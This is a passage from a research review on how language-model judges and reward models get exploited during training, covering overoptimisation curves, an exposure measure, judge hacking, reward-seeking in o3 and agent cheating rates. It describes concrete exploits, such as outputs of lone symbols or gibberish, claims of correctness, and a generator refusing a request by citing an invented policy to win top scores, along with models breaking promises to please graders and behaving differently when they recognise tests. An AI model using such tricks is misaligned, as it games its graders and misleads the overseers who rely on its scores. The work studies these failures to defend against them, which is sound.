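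*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a similar failure, without reinforcement learning, in a system that reviews contracts. One language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt to raise the system's score, and another judged whether the system's explanations matched human ones. The rewritten prompt made the system fill its explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faulty clauses.

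### High scores on narrow training data

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GuardAdvisor on most of their data, then used the rest for reinforcement learning. When the harmless requests in the two stages came from similar sources, the training reward became nearly perfect, but accuracy on harmless test requests fell, even with the stricter reward. GuardAdvisor may have learned to recognise familiar datasets, such as collections of trivia questions, which would not help it with unfamiliar harmless requests.

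They therefore added harmless datasets that the model had not seen during fine-tuning. They also balanced the categories of training data.

| Training | Accuracy on harmless requests | Accuracy on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
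| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

The average of the two accuracies rose from 83.4% to 90.5%, but the error rate on harmful requests also rose, from 2.2% to 14.1%. Training therefore made GuardAdvisor more accurate on average but less likely to flag requests as harmful, which might make it worse for a service where missed harm has serious consequences. The table doesn't include the run with near-perfect reward, so how much that run's accuracy fell is unknown.

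*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a gap between tuning and test results for a judge that scored directories of source code from 1 to 5. Its developers tuned the judge by rewriting its prompt, without changing the model. The judge gave exactly the reference score for 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%), but for only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the 28 include those 12, the judge matched the reference score for only 16 of the other 39 directories (41%).

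Overfitting probably explains some of this gap, but the labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The 80% figure is also imprecise, because 12 successes out of 15 give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%.

### Preferences for length, style and confidence

Even an evaluator that generalises well will learn the mistakes in its labels. If the people or models supplying the labels favour long or confident answers, the evaluator can earn reward by favouring such answers too.

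In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer. An older model often preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long.

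The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt, although the doubtful version would usually be better for people asking for advice.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five general models and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it in at least 88% of cases. Preferring a longer answer can therefore be correct, so a simple correlation between length and grade doesn't measure bias.

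Good style can also hide serious faults. The code judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* rated a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because the service never released some of its memory and would eventually crash under heavy use.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. Its answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes.

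They also proved that a developer can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction succeeded or moved the bias elsewhere. The developer also has to examine answers from a generator optimised against the corrected reward, and track features other than the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

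### Labels from other models

When a language model labels the training data, the labels can contain that model's own preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model in the same family, or from the judge's parent or child model.

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers calculated

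self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

For example, if the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the model's self-preference is 3. Comparing ranks for the same answer keeps a model from appearing biased just because it writes better answers.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by 0.97 places, which was close to the maximum possible because the other judges already placed its answers second on average.

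Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges may be responding to familiar style or reasoning. Ansari and colleagues also found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, though longer answers may have been more complete.

Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so these results compare the judges only with one another. A judge that ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do could sometimes be right.

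*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) addressed this problem by using criteria that a program could check. In one test, 12 models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. Eight were significantly more likely to overlook a failure in their own code than in code by unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it judged about 97% of all the tests correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates. A model may also miss a bug in its own code for the same reason it wrote the bug, without preferring its own style.

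On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was stricter with its own answers than with those of unrelated models. On a separate instruction-following test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

These studies suggest that a judge trained on one model's verdicts could learn to favour that model's answers. None of them measured self-preference before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether training makes it stronger.

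### Answers from newer models

Even accurate labels can become less useful as generators improve. A judge trained on last year's answers may have learned to spot obvious calculation mistakes, but newer models make subtler errors in longer, more convincing solutions.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems. They trained judges on answers from a weaker group of generators, which solved 17–26% of the problems, or from a stronger and mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. Each judge then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator.

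Every judge trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's. This could be because the training data was out of date or because the stronger group's answers are harder to grade. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger group's answers and compared both kinds of judge on the same test. The newer training data improved accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

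The reverse change caused fewer problems. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers graded the weaker group's answers about as well as judges trained on those weaker answers, and sometimes better. A developer could therefore replace an old judge with a new one without losing much accuracy on old outputs. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers also worked, and for two of the three models it nearly matched training a new judge from scratch.

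Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same generators. Testing a judge on new answers to questions from its training would therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions.

Singh and colleagues trained their judges with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not GRPO. The size of the loss may differ for judges trained with reinforcement learning, especially since the gain from newer data varied a lot between methods. It was small with supervised fine-tuning and largest with DPO.

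### Disagreement between people

An evaluator can differ from its labels without being wrong, because people can disagree for good reasons. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes earlier research in which disagreement persisted as more people rated the same items, so random mistakes could not fully explain it.

Annotators often disagree about safety labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined 15,383 posts from a hate speech dataset and found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of them. For 43% of the disputed posts in a separate test set, annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they agreed that the post was objectionable but not on how serious it was.

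Whether an evaluator appears to have drifted from human judgement can also depend on who supplies the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. Even when the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs.

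Jha also tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who switched from crowd labels to expert labels might therefore conclude that a judge had become worse, even if its verdicts had not changed.

Training on verdicts can hide disagreement among people. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and each training label comes from one person chosen at random. A judge that always picks A earns an average reward of 0.6. A judge that picks A 60% of the time, matching the human split, earns only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The reward therefore encourages the judge to give the same verdict every time, even though 40% of people would disagree.

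A developer can check for drift by collecting items on which several qualified people independently agree, then comparing the evaluator's verdicts on them before and after training. If the verdicts become less accurate, that is evidence that the evaluator has become worse. The test can miss drift on difficult questions, because people agree more readily on easy ones. On items where people disagree, a changed verdict may only be a move from one reasonable view to another, but an explanation is still wrong if it describes a fault that isn't there.

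Disputes can also come from careless work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that real differences of opinion are difficult to separate from low confidence and poor annotation. The study used mouse tracking to record which parts of each answer people read, which could help identify labels from people who missed something important.

The developer of a guard model can settle some disputes by writing a more precise policy. For example, a rule that defines when an offensive post becomes hate speech gives annotators and the model a common standard, even if some annotators would have defined it differently.

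## How a model learns to exploit the evaluator that rewards it

An evaluator can become less reliable after its training ends because the outputs it grades keep changing. Training the generator makes its higher-graded answers more common, including any that the evaluator grades too highly. Early research measured how far the grades then rise above the true quality. More recent work has tried to predict which of an evaluator's flaws a generator will exploit first.

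### Measured and true quality

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to grade thousands of answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold judge's score.

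They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Reinforcement learning, in this case PPO, changes the generator itself. For both methods, the researchers measured the distance from the original generator as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers, for example, gives a d of about 2.4. With the starting quality set to zero, the gold score followed

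d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more makes the result worse. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

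Random error in the reward model can explain why true quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects equally for good answers and lucky errors, so true quality rises by only half as much as the score. To explain the fall, the researchers point to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and it continues to do so when extra text no longer helps.

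Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a generator could improve for longer before quality fell. The generator's size mattered less. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for a 6-billion-parameter generator as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between the measured and gold scores was similar. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

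The gold judge was itself a reward model, so these experiments don't capture any difference between its preferences and people's. The generators were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't depend on one training method. But the curves describe only the average loss of quality, not which flaw in the evaluator causes it.

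### Judges that accept empty answers

Researchers can look for such flaws by giving a judge answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a range of judges on ten nearly empty answers. GPT-4o's false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs an evaluator accepts as good) reached 35% for answers made up only of punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1 also accepted some of the empty answers, and models trained specifically to grade did better but still made mistakes. The researchers' own retrained judges accepted almost none, but this result covers only ten known patterns, and a generator might find others.

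Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared tests of this kind with what happens in training. They started with rule-based checkers for mathematics, which compare a generator's final answer with the correct one. These checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, for instance because the generator gave an angle in degrees and the reference used radians. The rejection rate was higher for stronger generators. The researchers therefore added a language model to review the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the reviewer averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

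Fine-tuning then made the reviewer more accurate. Among labelled answers that the rules had rejected, it found 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But training the generator against the fine-tuned reviewer went worse. After about 450 steps, the generator's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which graded a sample of answers at each checkpoint, began to give lower grades. The generator had learned to output a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text instead of solving the problem. Its accuracy eventually collapsed, and even its best checkpoint scored only 55.6%.

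To test whether they could have predicted this, Huang and colleagues gave the reviewers 13 types of empty or manipulative answer. After fine-tuning, the reviewer accepted 35.0% of answers that contained only an authoritative claim to be correct, up from 21.7%. But it accepted 10.6% of meaningless text, down from 20.8%, even though meaningless text was one of the two exploits that the generator learned. The original reviewer also accepted many of the empty answers, yet the generator never exploited it. Measuring a judge's false-positive rate can therefore identify its flaws, but it doesn't predict which ones a generator will find.

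Another verifier in the study, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing an analysis first. It accepted almost none of the 13 types. When a generator trained against it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout.

### Exposure

A generator can learn to use a flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this condition with the judge's behaviour in a measure called exposure:

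exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards it receives per step at the start of training. In one run, the generator answered with a single symbol in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted that symbol on 69% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69, or about 4.3. The judge accepted an opening phrase with no reasoning after it on 86% of problems, but that phrase appeared in only 0.66% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.5, and the generator exploited the symbol first.

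Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges took turns as the only source of reward. Each judge saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the trained model's answer matched it. The researchers tracked 14 types of exploit, including symbols, random text, claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the judge.

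The generator produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the researchers planted them before reinforcement learning. To do this, they fine-tuned the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of the answers replaced by the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the generator. The experiments therefore test which planted pattern a generator will exploit first, and provide little evidence about whether it would discover one unaided. In three control runs without planted patterns, the generator exploited nothing.

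The generator exploited the evaluator in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6, and the one the generator produced most often came first in only 2. Since the 12 runs began from three fine-tuned generators, they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues then made predictions in advance for six runs from new starting points, with only two planted patterns each, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In four other runs, where a rule blocked one of the patterns, exposure predicted the right pattern in three and the false-positive rate in none.

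The false-positive rate still helps judge whether a pattern is dangerous. In the runs with the four main judges, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure's main advantage is in ranking the dangerous patterns.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, a pattern with an exposure of 2 took about 140 steps to become established, and one with an exposure of 4 took about 70. This makes sense if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to become established. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established within the 300 steps.

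That threshold helps explain why the control runs showed no exploitation. Even if a judge had accepted every pattern, the natural exposure would have been below 0.03. But a longer run or a more capable generator might still find an exploit. Huang and colleagues' generator, which was larger and trained for longer, learned to output symbols and meaningless text even though nobody had planted anything in its data. Lyu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning data containing about 1% cheating examples was enough for cheating to return during reinforcement learning.

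The first pattern to spread doesn't always remain the most common. In the run with the lone symbol, the opening phrase began to spread ten steps after the symbol and had replaced it by the end. Once symbols filled most groups, the average answer in a group passed about 69% of the time. The phrase passed more often, so it had the higher advantage. A developer who blocks the first exploit may therefore soon face another. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had come first in an earlier run, a different one took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had.

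### Hard prompts and accurate judges

All of this exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original generator had solved in only one or two of eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easier problems, which the generator had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, led to exploitation. Some patterns stayed rare in those runs despite an exposure as high as 9.4.

GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. Suppose the judge accepts only one of eight answers. The mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.463 and each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only answer in its group that receives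 a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

On easy problems, GRPO can even discourage the same exploit. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of all answers to hard problems and around 65% of answers to easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time would therefore do much better than average on hard problems, but slightly worse than average on easy ones, where it would become rarer. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, which might account for some of the difference. If difficulty is the main cause, developers face a trade-off, because easy problems can discourage the exploit but a generator has little left to learn from problems it can already solve.

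Lyu and colleagues also repeated the comparison between the fine-tuned judge and the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the generator's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original, and an empty opening phrase on 61%, against 37%. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns, so a judge can become more accurate on a generator's current answers while becoming easier to exploit with answers the generator might later learn to give.

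Some newer judges are still easy to exploit. Of two released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted one symbol on 84.7% of problems but almost no other pattern. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers saw no point in training against it. These tests used fixed strings, and a larger generator might find exploits outside the 14 types.

### Convincing wrong solutions

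Exploits that look like honest attempts are harder to catch than a lone symbol, which a person would notice at once and a developer could block with a rule. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, without planting any exploits. The judges read the whole solution but didn't see the correct answer. They gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "yes".

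In one accepted solution, the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. Most exploits were fluent solutions like this one, with a mistake in the arithmetic or the set-up.

The table shows results for four of the 12 pairings of judge and generator on problems held out from training.

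| Judge | Generator | Accepted by the judge, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. In the 2022 curves, quality first improved and then fell, whereas here the judge's flaws dominated almost from the start.

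To check whether the generators could have improved at all, Wang trained both with the correct answers as the reward. The larger generator gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges' grades had held it back. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve under a judge isn't evidence of exploitation. Its losses are stronger evidence, because it ended at 25% under the 3-billion-parameter judge and 2% under OLMo-2-1B, compared with 32% when it trained on correct answers.

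A judge's false-positive rate also changes as the generator learns. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of the smaller generator's wrong answers. Near the end of training it accepted 86%, although the judge had not changed. A developer who measured the rate only at the start would have greatly underestimated how many wrong answers the judge would later accept.

Accuracy during training could also make the developer overestimate progress. Under the same judge, the share of correct answers among the larger generator's training samples rose from 51% to as high as 74%, but accuracy had barely changed when Wang tested only the generator's most likely answers. Samples are partly random, and training had mostly made the generator give its most likely answer more consistently. Much the same happened early in the runs that rewarded correct answers, so this effect isn't a sign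 of exploitation.

### The judge's ability and its lead over the generator

Some judges withstood training much better than others, and researchers disagree about why. Kenton and colleagues, whom Wang quotes, argue that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the generator. On this view, a judge resists exploitation by being more capable than the generator, so one that works today could fail against next year's generator. Alternatively, the judge's own ability might matter most, whichever generator it is grading, in which case it could stay useful for longer.

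Most experiments can't separate the two explanations. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge speeds up exploitation, but a weaker judge has both less ability and a smaller lead. Wang therefore compared pairings in which the judge with the larger lead was the less able one. Ability is the judge's AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions before training. The lead compares that figure with the generator's accuracy, both in log odds. The last two columns show how many more wrong answers the judge comes to accept than it would have at the start, as a share of the largest possible increase.

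| Generator and judge | Judge's ability | Judge's lead | Steps until half are accepted | Share accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, judged by 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B, judged by 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B, judged by 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B, judged by 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

These results suggest that the judge's own ability protects it, rather than the size of its lead. The judge had a larger lead in the first pairing than in the second, and in the third than in the fourth, but in both comparisons the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely.

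The evidence from all 12 pairings is weaker. The share of wrong answers accepted late in training had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ability and −0.30 with its lead. Only the correlation with ability is clearly different from zero, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the lead could matter just as much. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. More runs of the same pairings would not help much, because with only two generators, the lead is the judge's ability on a different scale minus one of two fixed numbers, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together.

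The experiment also barely covers the case that Kenton and colleagues describe, because in 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the generator. In the other pairing, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge graded a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The generator exploited this judge no sooner than it had exploited a judge of its own size. But the judge could solve the problems about as well as the generator, so it wasn't clearly the weaker model. The question of weaker judges remains open, and it matters most to developers training their strongest model, because they may have no stronger judge to use.

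Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer new wrong answers, which fits the 2022 finding about larger reward models. But size alone doesn't make a judge resistant. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the acceptance rate was 37% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2. Wang also limits the conclusion about ability to general models used as judges without further training, since the fine-tuned reviewer of Huang and colleagues became both more accurate and easier to exploit. Both sets of results fit a simpler explanation, that a judge's resistance depends on how it grades the answers the generator can reach.

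### Evidence from larger models

The generators in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. There is less detailed evidence from commercial models, but one case from OpenAI resembles the small experiments. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and so did later models that OpenAI fine-tuned on some of those models' outputs. The habit was harmless, and the models trained with the reward model could acquire it just by occasionally mentioning a creature and receiving a higher score, without knowing anything about the reward model.

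A more capable model may learn a more general strategy: working out what a grader rewards and producing it. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and uses "grader" for any system that scores a model in training, tests it or monitors it in use. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because, when the grader is accurate, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to do the task well. Both models also earn the same reward, so training can't remove reward-seeking.

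Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If each copy favours what it was told the grader rewards, its belief about the grader must be influencing its behaviour.

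The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more often with the grader over users or developers on 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have increased the influence of graders in particular.

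In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. Learning to exploit one kind of flaw may make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

These results come from unreleased versions of o3 with artificial beliefs, so the percentages don't describe how often a finished product would break a promise. They do make it harder to predict exploits from exposure, which is how often a generator happens to produce a pattern before training. A model that reasons about its grader could look for a flaw on purpose, and might begin using a pattern it had never produced by chance. Reading the model's reasoning would catch some of these cases but probably not all. On tests designed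 to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%.

An experiment from August 2026 by Qi and colleagues, described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, bears on how far such behaviour spreads beyond graded tasks. As part of Anthropic's response to the break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, they deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Many tasks in such environments are faulty or impossible, so cheating is the easiest way to earn reward. The resulting model cheated readily on benchmarks. On safety tests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it would comply with such requests when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader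 was clearly visible.

This suggests that the model had learned to behave badly in a particular setting rather than becoming generally malicious. The blog's author calls this potentially great news if the result holds more widely. According to the same account, John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 curves, distinguishes automatic checks, which can be hacked outright, from graders that apply a looser rubric, which can only be flattered or gamed. People are more like the second kind of grader, so a model trained on such grades may treat its users in the same way. If so, exploits learned from a language-model judge would show up in ordinary use as persuasive style and overconfidence, which are harder to notice than outright hacking.

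Cheating rates also differ widely among current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Gray Swan lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%). *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test with different tasks, found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 older models, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks as well as the model.

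Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day. If each of 100 opportunities carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance would be about 98%.

The company says that models often learn this habit in training, when they find that they can pass a check without doing the task. It tested finished agents, so its rates can't show which part of training produced the habit or whether a language-model judge was involved. Low rates may also understate how often some models cheat. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised a choice between a user's and a grader's preferences as a test, and gave the answer that favoured the user. An agent that recognises one of Gray Swan's scenarios as a test could likewise avoid cheating there and still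 cheat in ordinary work.

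## Whether reasoning and written rubrics make evaluators harder to exploit

A developer can try to make a judge harder to exploit by letting it reason before grading or giving it a written list of criteria. Both changes usually make a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but Lyu and colleagues found that an accurate judge can still be easy to exploit.

### Judges with and without reasoning

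*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, used a gold judge, as OpenAI's 2022 experiments had, to test the effect of reasoning. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length. It scored answers to general chat instructions from 0 to 9. About 164,000 of these scores became training data for smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

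The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned, through distillation, to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO training with a squared-error reward then mainly taught them to finish their output properly, and the share of malformed gradings fell from 5–10% to less than 1%. Reasoning judges need more compute to train and run, so the largest had 8 billion parameters.

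Three generators, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a judge that assigned 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to 8 would give a reward of 7.4. The gold judge graded the generators' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions, but its grades did not affect the reward.

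Every generator trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold scores and let them peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Wang also found that larger judges in a family limited exploitation but did not stop it.

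The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to solve the problem. Their generators' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and stayed high. Generators trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their scores still fell afterwards.

### An exploit that worked on the gold judge

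In one output, the trained Llama model refused a user's request for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. It claimed that a policy banned such essays and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. No such policy existed, but gpt-oss-120b treated the claim as true and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The model used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. The sudden rise in gold scores therefore probably occurred when the generators discovered such strategies.

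After seeing similar tricks in early experiments, the researchers had already instructed the judge to look for answers crafted to earn a high score and to treat them as very poor. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target the new strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On 250 creative writing prompts, the trained Llama model scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1, 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 36.4% for an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On 500 harder prompts, many of them about software or mathematics, the trained model scored 39.1%. The other two generators did less well on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

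Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with o3's 86.8%. Its outputs added requirements to the user's request, and its answer already met those requirements. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's real requirements, which biased its verdicts towards the trained model.

### Using one strong model as the standard

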